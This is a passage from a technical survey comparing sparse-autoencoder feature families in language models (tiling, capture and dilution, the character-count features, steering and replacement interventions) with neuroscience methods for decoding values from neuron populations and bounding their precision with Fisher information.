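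Both projects found automatic or quick labelling unreliable. T-Tech reports that machine-written descriptions of the position features often sound plausible but miss what the features track. Gurnee and colleagues initially saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks and could not tell them apart by reading examples. They found the differences only when they measured tuning curves on texts built for the purpose.

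In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. SAEs were available only for the Gemma models. At several layers, they took the 20 SAE features that varied most with each quantity and called a feature selective if its peak activation was more than three times its mean. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, 15 features were selective for bracket depth, 12 for magnitude, 8 for table row and 7 for indentation.

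The magnitude result illustrates that selective features need not tile anything. The tuning curves for magnitude are erratic, and the average activations for successive magnitudes do not follow an orderly path. Bassi and Tomar add that no feature rises or falls steadily with magnitude, but this is not evidence against tiling, since a narrow feature has to rise and then fall.

Bassi and Tomar's data cast doubt on their description of brackets as a clean case of tiling. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 stands apart. Probes identified at least 99% of the depths they were trained on but only 53% to 57% of new ones, where guessing would give 9%. Of the three features plotted, one detects depth 0, one rises steadily, and one peaks at the greatest depth, so none peaks in the middle of the range. The models may mainly distinguish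 the inside of brackets from the outside. Table columns are better evidence for an ordered curve, since probes were correct on more than 98% of new examples in all three models.

Bassi and Tomar propose that clean curves appear when the value follows from the current token, and poor ones when the model has to combine information from several places. This doesn't fit well, because a bracket token does not determine its own depth, and the character count, which has the clearest family so far, depends on every earlier token in the line. Only a handful of quantities have been tested, so it is unclear which ones language models represent in this way.

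### Why a sparse dictionary divides a curve

Sparse dictionaries produced narrow units long before anyone applied them to language models. Olshausen and Field (1996) trained one on small patches of natural photographs, with a penalty that kept most entries inactive for any one patch. Although the training did not specify edges, the learned entries resembled short edges at particular positions and orientations, much like the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped in V1. The result depends on the structure of photographs as well as on the penalty, since pure noise has no edges for a sparse dictionary to learn.

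Sengupta and colleagues (2018) showed how non-negative activity can lead to tiling. They studied networks that give similar responses to similar inputs and dissimilar responses to different ones. Suppose we measure the similarity of two responses z and z′ as

Σ_i z_i z′_i.

If activities can be negative, two broadly tuned units are enough to represent a circle, one responding with cos θ and the other with sin θ. The similarity of the responses to θ and θ′ is then cos(θ − θ′), which is zero for angles 90° apart because a positive product cancels a negative one. If activities can't be negative, nothing cancels, so the similarity is zero only if no unit is active for both angles. Distant angles therefore need separate units, while nearby angles share some. Sengupta and colleagues proved that for circles, spheres and other symmetric shapes, the best solutions have localized tuning curves. An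 SAE is trained for a different goal, reconstructing its input, but its activities are also non-negative.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The features of each SAE tiled the circle, and each feature covered a narrower range in the SAEs with more features. The points did not come from a neural network, so the tiling came entirely from the SAE.

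A short calculation explains the result. Their encoder subtracts a learned threshold t before the ReLU, so on a circle of radius 1, a feature whose encoder points in direction c has an activity proportional to

max(0, cos(θ − c) − t).

The feature's tuning curve is the part of a cosine wave above the threshold t. The feature is active over half the circle when t = 0 and over a quarter when t = 0.71.

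Four features at right angles with t = 0 can already rebuild every point exactly, so extra features do not help with accuracy. They help with the sparsity penalty, which here is proportional to the total activity. A point that lies exactly on a dictionary vector needs a total activity of 1. A point halfway between two neighbouring vectors needs

1 / cos(180°/n),

where n is the number of evenly spaced features. That is 1.41 for four features, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Narrow features are cheaper because a dictionary vector is always close by, and the saving soon becomes tiny. This agrees with the experiment, in which the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of features.

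But when the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from new features at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The threshold is a likely reason. A feature with t = 0.71 never becomes active at a radius of 0.5, and its range widens from 90° at a radius of 1 to about 139° at a radius of 2. Features without a threshold keep the same range at every radius. Since real features vary in strength, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath consider this the strongest argument against the worry that SAEs use most of their capacity on a few common curves.

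Suppose the i-th most common variable occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a variable falls as n^−β when n features represent it. If β is smaller than α, adding features to common curves reduces the loss more than finding rare variables does. In a simulation with α = 0.5, one such curve and otherwise simple on-or-off variables, a sparse autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million variables. Almost all its other features tiled the curve.

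If this happened in practice, many features would have dictionary vectors almost parallel to their neighbours'. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found at most about a hundred such pairs, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In the one SAE they examined further, the partner was always a dead feature, meaning one that was never active. This rules out only very fine tiling. If the 24 features on the circle are evenly spaced, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.966, just below the threshold. Many more features have near-parallel neighbours in an SAE for InceptionV1, but those may be duplicates, which the penalty hardly discourages.

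The character-count family does not fit either outcome neatly. Its curve occupies six dimensions, so two features per dimension would make twelve, close to the ten that Gurnee and colleagues found. But each of those features covers a narrow range of the curve, and the ranges were very similar across crosscoders of different sizes, rather than getting finer in larger ones. The toy experiments may not be a good guide to this family, because spheres lack the twists of the count curve, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath say they do not know how such twists affect an SAE.

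### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can also represent a curve without dividing it. A circle lies in a plane, so a few features whose dictionary vectors span the plane can rebuild all of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. In their definition, an SAE captures a curve to within ε if one fixed set S of features satisfies

‖x − Σ_{i∈S} z_i D_i‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the curve, where D_i is the dictionary vector of feature i. The set may have no more members than the curve has dimensions, six in the case of the character count. (Non-negative activities make this strict. Two dictionary vectors can rebuild only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.)

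The SAE can instead tile the curve, using different features for different parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each stretch of the curve has its own feature, and the features' ranges hardly overlap. In dilution, several partly redundant features are active at every point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the curve.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
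|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the family | At most the number of dimensions | Much larger | Much larger |
| Active at one value | All | One or very few | Several, partly redundant |
| Any two features | Active together | Rarely active together | Together for some pairs, apart for others |

All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, so they can't be told apart by a low error. Claude's count features are not a case of capture, because most of them are inactive at any given count. With ten features for six dimensions, the family is smaller than one would expect from the other two columns. It is closest to shattering, but the ranges of neighbouring features overlap.

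To see when each form occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed the shapes in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by summing points from four randomly chosen shapes. Then they trained SAEs with 512 features, varying the number allowed to be active at once from 3 to 25. Unrelated shapes shared features when this limit was lowest, and many redundant features were active at each point when it was highest. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features.

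That best value of four active features is surprisingly low. The shapes average about 2.6 dimensions, so capturing the four in a data point should take about ten active features. With only four, most of the shapes can have just one each. The peak may therefore reflect the best partial match. A separate analysis of which features are active together gave the cleanest groups at about 8 to 16. The same data produced capture or dilution depending on how many active features the experimenter allowed.

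For real activations, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and variables such as temperature, age, colour and the day of the week. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens. For each variable, they added features one at a time, starting with those whose dictionary vectors explained the most variation, and measured how much of the curve the set could rebuild. The share kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions before it levelled off, whereas with compact capture it would have levelled off much earlier. They classified the SAEs as diluted because of this result and the mixture of narrow and broad tuning curves.

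The published curve averages over variables and SAE types, so some variables may do better than others. The result also comes from a later layer than the count features, and from different kinds of dictionary. It is a reason to check whether a larger number of less tidy features accompany the ten smooth ones, but it does not imply that Claude's family is an artefact of selection.

Changing the type of SAE also changed the features. Bhalla and colleagues mapped which feature responded most strongly in each part of the space around the days of the week. The regions were wedges around the centre in SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activities, and had straight borders in SAEs that penalise total activity. The researchers found little agreement between SAEs when they compared dictionary vectors, but strong agreement when they compared the activities for points along one variable. The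 SAEs had divided the curve differently but still represented the same values as close together.

Gurnee and colleagues found more stable features, but they varied the dictionary's size, not its type. They suggest that the start of the line fixes the position of the first feature, which in turn fixes the positions of the others. A circle such as the days of the week has no start, so an SAE could shift the whole family around it without increasing its loss. If this explanation is right, families should be more reproducible for variables with ends than for circular ones.

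### What a family's size and spacing can reveal

The number of features in a family is a poor measure of how finely the network represents the variable, because it depends on the sparsity setting, the type of SAE and the dimensions the curve occupies. It may also depend on how often the variable occurs. In the model of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, the best number of features for a variable with frequency p is proportional to p^(1/(1+β)). With β = 0.05, their estimate for spheres of six to eight dimensions, a variable that is twice as common gets about 1.9 times as many features. Two families may therefore differ in size only because one variable appears more often in the SAE's training text.

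Widths and spacing can be more informative, provided that another method confirms them. The count features widen at higher counts, for instance, and so do the response curves of the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained, which do not use the dictionary. The widening is therefore at least partly a property of the residual stream, where high counts resemble their neighbours more than low counts do, rather than an artifact of the dictionary. Probes trained after successive early layers also have progressively narrower response curves, which suggests that the network sharpens its estimate over those layers.

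The spacing of the features may add no information beyond the average activations. If the features' peaks lie at equal distances along the curve of those averages, their uneven spacing in characters just reflects how quickly the average activations change at each character count, which researchers can measure without an SAE. Only a departure from equal distances would need a separate explanation, either in the network or in the SAE's training.

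A neuron's tuning curve is a more direct fact about the network than an SAE feature is. The number of curve neurons in InceptionV1, and their preferred orientations and widths, follow from the trained weights and do not depend on the tool used to analyse the network. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' activities before that step would change what the network computes. A transformer's residual stream has no such step applied to its individual entries. Removing a curve detector deletes part of the network, whereas removing an SAE feature subtracts a vector that another SAE training run might have divided differently.

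Gorton's additional curve features show that studying only neurons can miss some features. Tiling in language models also appears in parts of the model itself, not only in SAE features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line. Their response curves overlap and together cover the last stretch before the limit.

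## Reading a value from the whole bank

Neuroscientists use several methods to read a value from a whole bank. These methods give nearly the same value when the bank is complete and regular, but their results can differ greatly when members are missing, which is common in feature families.

### Three formulas

Draw an arrow for every cell, pointing in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the number of spikes it fires in a short time window. The population vector is the sum of these arrows:

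P = Σ_i n_i u_i,

where n_i is the spike count of cell i and u_i is an arrow of length one in its preferred direction c_i. The estimate is the direction in which P points.

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, described how 475 cells in the motor cortex of monkeys could represent the direction of a reach. In 1986 the same researchers had added up arrows for 224 such cells, each drawn along the cell's preferred direction and scaled by its firing rate minus a baseline b_i, roughly the cell's average rate over all directions. A cell that fires below its baseline therefore pushes the estimate away from its preferred direction. The sum pointed close to the direction of the actual reach, even though the cells are broadly tuned. Each cell's rate follows the cosine of the angle between the reach and its preferred direction,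 so it changes with reaches in almost any direction.

Maximum likelihood uses the full tuning curves instead of just the preferred directions. It picks the value that makes the observed spike counts most probable, which requires a model of the noise. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, in which a cell with an expected count of m fires n spikes with probability mⁿe⁻ᵐ/n!. If the cells vary independently, their probabilities multiply. Taking the logarithm and leaving out terms that don't depend on θ gives

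L(θ) = Σ_i n_i ln f_i(θ) − Σ_i f_i(θ),

where f_i(θ) is the expected count of cell i in the window. The first sum favours values at which the active cells should be active. The second sum lets silence count as evidence. If a cell fires no spikes, only −f_i(θ) remains of its contribution, which lowers the score of values near its preferred one.

The Bayesian version adds a prior, P(θ), which describes how probable each value is before anyone looks at the spikes:

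ln P(θ | n) = L(θ) + ln P(θ) + constant.

Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, used this formula to estimate a rat's position x from its place cells. Their prior was the fraction of time the rat had spent at each position. They also added a continuity constraint, because a rat can't cross a maze in an instant. To apply it, they multiplied the probability of each position by

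exp(−‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖² / 2σ²),

where x_{t−1} is the previous estimate. They let σ vary between 20 and 60 cm and made it larger in places where the rat usually ran faster.

### Eight cells, then seven

For example, eight cells might have preferred directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and fire 1, 4, 9, 6, 1, 0, 0 and 0 spikes in one time window. Each cell contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its spike count. The horizontal parts of the arrows add up to −1.4 and the vertical parts to 16.1, so the population vector points to about 95°.

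For maximum likelihood, suppose every cell has the tuning curve

f(d) = 9 exp(2(cos d − 1)),

where d is the angle from its preferred direction. The expected count is 9 at the peak and half that 49° away. Maximum likelihood also gives 95°, and the reason is visible in the formula. The logarithm of this tuning curve is 2 cos d plus a constant, so the first sum in L(θ) becomes

2 Σ_i n_i cos(θ − c_i) + constant.

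The part that depends on θ is twice the length of P measured along direction θ, which is greatest when θ points the same way as P. The second sum is the expected total for the whole bank. Neighbouring curves rise where one curve falls, so this total is about 22.2 spikes for every direction and can't move the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues showed that many readouts share this structure. Each picks the value that maximizes

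Σ_i n_i φ_i(θ) + A(θ),

where φ_i(θ) is the support that one spike from cell i gives to the value θ, and A(θ) does not depend on the spikes. For the population vector, φ_i is a cosine and A is zero. For maximum likelihood, φ_i is ln f_i and A is minus the sum of the tuning curves. The two methods therefore agree if the logarithm of every curve is the same cosine, apart from a shift and a constant, and the curves add up to a constant.

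Cosine-tuned cells in the motor cortex don't meet the first condition, because the logarithm of a cosine plus a baseline is not a cosine. In simulations with many such cells, maximum likelihood was more accurate than the population vector. With only two cells at right angles, the population vector was more accurate for directions far from both preferred directions, but its average error over all directions was slightly larger (26.5° compared with 25.4°).

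If the electrodes missed the 135° cell, the population vector would shift to about 77°, because nothing would balance the cells on the other side. Subtracting the baseline, as Georgopoulos and colleagues did, reduces this error because the missing cell then counts as firing at its average rate instead of not firing at all. Each of these cells averages about 2.8 spikes over all directions, and subtracting that amount gives an estimate of 86°.

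Maximum likelihood stays near 94° if the formula includes only the seven recorded cells. Their curves no longer add up to a constant, and the expected total is lower around 135°. The formula therefore penalizes those directions less, which almost cancels the pull away from the gap. If the experimenter keeps the eighth curve in the formula and enters a count of zero, maximum likelihood also gives 77°. The swing therefore comes from treating the missing cell as silent, not from losing its six spikes.

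Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If the 135° cell appears twice in the data, the population vector moves to 106°. Maximum likelihood, with the cell's tuning curve also entered twice, moves only to 96°, but it understates the uncertainty because it treats the copy as independent evidence.

A prior affects the estimate most when there are few spikes. Suppose we use all eight cells, the previous estimate was 80°, and we expect the new value to lie around it with a standard deviation of 20°. The original 21 spikes then give an estimate of 92°, close to the 95° they gave without the prior. A single spike from the 90° cell would give 82°, much closer to the previous estimate than to the cell's 90°.

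### Reading a rat's position

Wilson and McNaughton (1993) recorded between 73 and 148 cells at a time from the hippocampus of three rats that searched for chocolate pellets in a box. Only 24 to 40 of each rat's cells had clear place tuning there. For each second, they compared the pattern of firing rates across the cells with the average pattern at every location and took the best match as the estimate of the rat's location. After subtracting about 5 cm for the imprecision of the camera tracking, they found an average error of about 5 cm in two rats and 2 cm in the third, which had the most cells.

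These errors are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters computed the average patterns from the same stretch of recording that they then read. Their extrapolation to larger banks was also optimistic. From random samples of one rat's cells, they estimated that about 130 cells would reduce the error to 1 cm, but the third rat's 141 cells of the same type gave an error of about 2 cm.

The experiment also showed that a readout needs stable tuning curves. When Wilson and McNaughton removed a partition and the rats entered an unfamiliar half of the box, the readout error there was high at first, then fell over the next several minutes as more cells developed reliable place fields. The error in the familiar half did not increase.

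Zhang and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They computed tuning curves from the first half of a session and used them to estimate the rat's position in the second half, with one-second windows. One rat ran on a figure-eight track about 94 by 81 cm, the other on a single rectangular loop. Converted to centimetres, the average errors were:

| Readout | 25 cells, figure-eight track | 30 cells, rectangular track |
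|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 31 cm | 20 cm |
| Template matching | 26 cm | 16 cm |
| Bayesian | 19 cm | 6 cm |
| Bayesian with continuity | 7 cm | 4 cm |

For positions, the population vector averages the centres of the place fields, weighted by spike count. If two cells with fields on opposite sides of a loop fire in the same time window, the average can fall in the middle, where the rat never goes. The other methods also had an advantage in this test because their formulas included how often the rat had visited each position.

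Template matching adds the tuning curves of the active cells, so two distant fields produce two peaks. The Bayesian method multiplies the curves, so a position scores well only if all active cells could have fired there. This usually leaves one sharp peak, but a single stray spike can rule out the correct position if the cell's measured rate there is zero. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a small constant to all rates sometimes helped slightly.

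The noise model is wrong in several ways. Place cells fire in bursts, so very short gaps between spikes are more common than in a Poisson process, and their firing follows a rhythm of several cycles per second. The assumption that cells fire independently holds better, but partly just because most of the place fields do not overlap and most pairs of cells seldom fire together. Even so, the smallest errors in the table are comparable to the imprecision of the camera tracking and only about twice the theoretical minimum.

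The continuity constraint helped the first rat far more than the second. The first rat's cells fired less overall, and in 4.3% of the one-second windows none of them fired. Without the constraint, the estimated position sometimes jumped across the maze, mostly when the rat had stopped for food. Many of these jumps are probably errors caused by too few spikes. Zhang and colleagues point out that others may reflect real activity in the hippocampus while the animal looks around or plans its next move. A constraint that assumes the cells always represent the rat's current position would remove both kinds of jump, and removing either kind would count as an improvement in accuracy.

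### Whether the brain uses the same information

Brette (2019), in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?*, objects that such a relation between spikes and stimuli may exist only for the experimenter. The experimenter can fit a tuning curve because they observe both the rat and the spikes, whereas the rest of the brain receives the spikes without an outside view of the rat.

Every readout that Zhang and colleagues tested could run on a simple network with one output cell for each possible position. Cell i connects to the output cell for position x with strength φ_i(x). Each output cell sums its inputs and adds a fixed term A(x), and the estimate is the position whose output cell is most active. The formulas are therefore simple enough for neurons to compute, but this isn't evidence that the brain does compute them.

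The tuning curves cannot settle the matter either, because a cell's preferred direction can differ from the direction in which it pushes behaviour. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary motor neurons that vary independently and push the arm in different directions. If one pushes towards 0° and the other towards 60°, an experimenter who records the neurons and the resulting movements would find preferred directions of −30° and 90° respectively, each at right angles to the other neuron's push. The preferred directions match the pushes only if the pushes are at right angles to each other.

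To find out what a neuron's activity does, experimenters have to change it. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) did this in a visual area of monkeys where neighbouring cells prefer similar directions of motion. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots, only some of which moved together, and reported which of two opposite directions they saw. On some trials, the experimenters passed a weak current through an electrode in this area. This shifted the monkeys' choices towards the preferred direction of the cells near the electrode's tip. Later stages of the brain therefore treated extra spikes from these cells as evidence for the direction that their tuning curves indicate.

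The experiment could not identify the formula, however, because it allowed only two answers. Extra spikes from cells that prefer upward motion would make "up" more likely whether the formula was a population vector, maximum likelihood or a simple comparison between two groups of cells.

Robinson and colleagues (2020) ran a comparable test on place cells. Mice ran along a virtual track to a rewarded location while the experimenters identified place cells under a microscope and activated chosen ones with light. Activating a small number of cells whose fields lay at the rewarded location made the mice more likely to lick as though they had arrived there. Earlier evidence that place cells guide navigation came mostly from recordings and from damage to the hippocampus, neither of which can show how activity in a particular set of place cells affects behavior.

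Both experiments added activity to a bank that was already responding to something else. The dots were still moving on the screen and the mouse could still see the track, so the stimulated cells competed with the rest of the bank. A stronger test would move the entire pattern from one value to another, which experimenters have done with the heading signal in flies and which is easy to do in an artificial network.

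### Estimating a value from features

The closest equivalent of a population vector for the character count is a weighted average of the features' preferred counts:

ĉ = Σ_i z_i c_i / Σ_i z_i,

where z_i is the activity of feature i. For illustration, suppose that features with preferred counts of 35, 45, 55 and 65 each have a triangular tuning curve that reaches zero 10 characters from its peak. At a count of 52, the 45 feature has an activity of 0.3 and the 55 feature an activity of 0.7. The weighted average is 52.

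If the catalogue lacks the 55 feature, the average is 45, because only one known feature is active. It stays at 45 until the true count reaches 55. At 55 no known feature is active, so there is no estimate, and just above 55 the average jumps to 65. A missing feature therefore harms the estimate more when features are narrow than it did with the broad cells of the earlier example, where several neighbours still responded.

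The full tuning curves can fill this gap too. The 45 feature has an activity of 0.3 at counts of 38 and 52. If the count were 38, the 35 feature would also be active. It isn't, so the count must be 52. This works only if the same count always produces about the same activity.

The Poisson formula itself does not apply to features, because a feature's activity is not a spike count. A researcher has to measure how that activity varies across texts before calculating a likelihood. The same unusual word can affect several features, so they may also vary together, and multiplying their probabilities would then exaggerate the evidence.

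Researchers can avoid the catalogue altogether by using the curve of average activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe projecting an activation onto the six-dimensional subspace that contains most of this curve and taking the nearest point as the model's estimate. They treat the length of the projection as a measure of the model's confidence. If x is the projected activation and μ_c is the projected average for count c, the estimate is the c with the smallest distance ‖x − μ_c‖. Squaring the distance and dropping the part that doesn't depend on c shows that this is the same as maximizing

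x · μ_c − ½‖μ_c‖².

Like the readouts for neurons, this one computes the support for each value from a weighted sum of the measurements and a fixed term that corrects for differences between the values. The result is also the maximum-likelihood estimate if activations have Gaussian scatter around the curve, with the same spread in every direction and at every count. If they scatter more in some directions than in others, the nearest point may not be the most probable one.

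The nearest-point method doesn't depend on which features an SAE finds, but the dictionary vectors of an incomplete set of features can still help locate the curve. Bhalla and colleagues took only the three best features for days of the week and the three best for colours, and tried several ways to recover the shape of each variable. Projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the three dictionary vectors worked best. Using the features' activities as coordinates, or rebuilding the activations from those three features alone, was less faithful. The dictionary vectors can span the right subspace even when the features' activities miss some of the variation within it.

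A linear probe can read a value accurately even when the model does not store it along a straight line. A probe after an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku explains 98.5% of the variation in the character count, but Gurnee and colleagues stress that this does not show the count is stored linearly. The model's average activations for each count trace a twisting curve. A linear readout can still work if the curve advances fairly steadily along one direction in the subspace.

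A strong prior could also make a readout accurate even if the activations contribute little. The character count grows by exactly the length of each new token, so a readout with this rule built in could follow the count perfectly from the previous value and the text, with no information from the network. A fair test of what the activations contain must leave out such a rule.

### Replacing one value with another

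To find out whether Claude uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues changed it. In their main example, the lines of a passage are at most 50 characters long, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its full stop the word needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and the model predicts a line break. They then replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

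x′ = x − μ_42 + μ_c.

This intervention keeps whatever is particular to the passage and changes only the part that varies with the character count. The researchers applied it at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, always setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two tokens consistent. Changing only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the model's line-break predictions.

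They also set this subspace of the activations to zero in one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. For comparison, they removed a random subspace of the same size. A subspace can carry other information too, so the damage from removing it is not always specific to the variable of interest. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the model uses the subspace at nearly every token, which leaves little room for other information. The small effect on other tokens supports this view.

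The replacement experiment is strong evidence that the model uses the count. The result is harder to interpret for high counts, because their averages also reflect nearness to the end of the line.

Besides the shift from Wednesday towards Thursday in Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the averages, or centroids, for other variables, in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code or describing a temperature in words. The outputs again changed smoothly.

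A straight path between centroids stays close to the curve only if the two values are near each other. If the seven days of the week lay evenly on a circle, the midpoint between Wednesday and Thursday would be 10% closer to the centre than the days are. The midpoint between Wednesday and Saturday would be 78% closer, in a region that might not correspond to any day. To change a value by a large amount, it is safer to go through the values in between or to replace the old value directly.

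### Why pushing one feature can fail

Researchers often try to steer a model by adding one feature's dictionary vector to its activations. Unlike replacement, this leaves the old value in place.

Suppose a variable lies on a circle of radius 1, the activation is at 0°, and a narrow feature's dictionary vector points to 90°. Adding that vector once moves the activation to 45° and stretches it to a length of 1.41. Adding it five times gives an angle of 79° and a length of 5.1. Adding more never reaches 90°, because the original component at 0° remains. Subtracting the old position and adding the new one reaches 90° with a length of 1.

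A transformer rescales its activations before each layer uses them, which removes some of the excess length. But rescaling applies to the whole vector, so a very large push also shrinks everything else in it, including information unrelated to the variable.

When the curve twists, as it does for the character count, the result may lie off the curve and not resemble any value. If the text has reached 45 characters and a researcher switches on a feature for 100, features for both counts are active at once. If they are equally active, a weighted average would give about 72, although no feature for 72 is active. Components that combine the activations in different ways could respond as if the count were 45, 72 or 100. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the unreliability of steering with single features to such points off the curve.

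The brain experiments also added activity without removing the old pattern, but still shifted behaviour in the expected direction. This may be because Salzman and colleagues stimulated many similarly tuned cells together during an ambiguous visual display. The connections between neurons may also pull a distorted pattern back towards a normal one. In a language model, the added activity has to compete with a value that the text determines exactly, and later layers may not repair the result.

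Removing the old value completely requires knowing every member of the family that is active at that value. If five are active and the researcher switches off only the three they know of, the other two still represent part of the old value. Adding the features for a new value then produces a mixture of old and new. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network ignores the variable.

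Replacing the average activation at the same layer can help distinguish these cases. If this changes the model's behaviour but changing the known features does not, the network uses something that is missing from the catalogue or badly described in it. If neither has an effect, the network may not use the variable at that layer, or a second copy elsewhere may make up for the change.

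## How precisely a bank can represent a value

Even the best readout makes errors if the same value produces different responses on different occasions. Fisher information sets a lower limit on those errors. It depends only on the tuning curves and the noise, so the limit holds for every readout that is right on average. The limit is harder to apply to an artificial network, which responds identically every time it receives the same text.

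### Fisher information

If the probability of the observed spikes drops steeply on either side of the maximum-likelihood estimate, the spikes rule out the neighbouring values, and if it drops slowly, they leave many values open. Fisher information measures this steepness:

J(θ) = E[(d ln P(n | θ) / dθ)²],

where P(n | θ) is the probability of the spike counts n when the value is θ, and E averages over all the counts that θ could produce. By a theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/J, so its typical error is at least 1/√J.

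For one Poisson cell with an expected count m, the derivative inside the brackets is (n − m)m′/m, where m′ is the change in m per degree. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the average of the square is m′²/m. Independent cells simply add their contributions. With firing rates f_i and a window of T seconds,

J(θ) = T Σ_i f_i′(θ)² / f_i(θ).

A cell contributes nothing to precision at its preferred value, because its tuning curve is flat there. If the curve is a Gaussian with standard deviation w, the cell contributes most at a distance of √2 w from the peak.

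Now space such cells evenly, Δ degrees apart. When the curves overlap well, an integral can replace the sum:

J = (TA / Δw⁴) ∫ x² exp(−x²/2w²) dx = √(2π) TA / (Δw).

The information is the same for every value. It is proportional to the density of cells, 1/Δ, and to their peak rate, and inversely proportional to their width.

For example, take 72 cells spaced 5° apart around a circle, each with a width w of 30° and a peak of 40 spikes per second. Over 0.1 seconds, J is about 0.067 per square degree, so the typical error is at least 3.9°. With only the best-placed cell, the typical error would be at least about 17°.

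Counting spikes is a simpler way to get the same number. The whole bank fires about 60 spikes in that time, and J equals the number of spikes divided by w². Each spike therefore works like one measurement with a standard deviation of 30°, and averaging 60 of them reduces the error to 30°/√60. Halving the error takes four times as many spikes, whether they come from more cells, higher rates or a longer window.

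Spike counts in real neurons tend to vary more than the Poisson model predicts. After comparing three visual areas under the Poisson assumption, *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* therefore repeats the analysis with measured variances. If the variance were twice the mean, the limit in the example would rise to about 5.5°.

### Width and the number of variables

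Halving the width w of the curves makes each spike four times as informative, since the information per spike is 1/w², but it also halves the number of cells that respond to any one value. The total information therefore doubles.

With more variables, narrowing the curves silences more cells. If cells fill a space of D dimensions at a fixed density and have the same width in every direction, the number of spikes is proportional to w^D, and

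J ∝ w^D / w² = w^(D−2).

In two dimensions, the width of the tuning curves does not affect the information about each variable. In three, doubling the width produces eight times as many spikes, each a quarter as informative, so the information about each variable doubles. Zhang and Sejnowski (*Neuronal Tuning*, 1999) derived a general rule of this kind that does not depend on the exact shape of the curves or the distribution of spikes, and that allows some correlated noise.

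The rule assumes a space without edges. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, found that when the range is finite, narrow tuning is better in two dimensions as well as one, and that there is an optimal width in three or more dimensions. Once a tuning curve covers most of the range, widening it further adds few responding cells but still makes each spike less informative.

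According to *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, cells represent one variable most precisely when they are tuned narrowly to it and broadly to all the others. The narrow tuning makes each spike informative about that variable, and the broad tuning keeps more cells active. In the same analysis, however, the code becomes much worse when the tuning curves are extremely narrow and don't overlap enough.

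If the 72 cells had a width of 1° instead of 30°, the formula would give an error limit of 0.7°. But in a direction midway between two preferred values, the nearest cells are 2.5° away and together fire an average of only 0.35 spikes in 0.1 seconds. About 70% of the time, no cell in the bank fires during that window, and any estimate is a guess. At a preferred value, one cell fires strongly, but its curve is flat there and its neighbours are silent, so the spikes barely distinguish small changes. The integral is accurate to within about 13% as long as the width is at least half the spacing, but its accuracy falls quickly below that. Even where the integral is accurate, the Cramér–Rao limit is only realistic if there are enough spikes to rule out distant values.

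### Noise that the whole bank shares

If every cell varied independently, a large enough bank could represent a value as precisely as one liked. But the signal that reaches the bank may already be slightly wrong, for instance because of noise in the eye. All the cells then respond as if the value were θ + δ instead of θ. The response of cell i shifts by about f_i′δ, so if δ has variance ε, this error adds

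ε f_i′ f_j′

to the covariance of cells i and j, where f now stands for the expected count. No readout can tell such a shift from a real change in the value, and adding cells does not help, because they all share it.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, call these differential correlations, and argue that no other kind limits the information in a large bank. If J₀ is the information without the shared error, then

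J = J₀ / (1 + εJ₀), which is the same as 1/J = 1/J₀ + ε.

The variance of the shared error is simply added to the variance that the rest of the noise causes. Suppose it is 4 square degrees, a standard deviation of 2°:

| Cells | Smallest error, independent noise | Smallest error with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3.9° | 4.4° |
| 720 | 1.2° | 2.3° |
| 7,200 | 0.4° | 2.04° |
| Unlimited | 0° | 2° |

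Moreno-Bote and colleagues also found that removing correlations does not necessarily increase the information. If arousal raises all firing rates by the same percentage, the cells become correlated, but the peak of activity across the bank gets taller without moving. A good readout is already unaffected by the change in height, so it gains little from removing the correlation.

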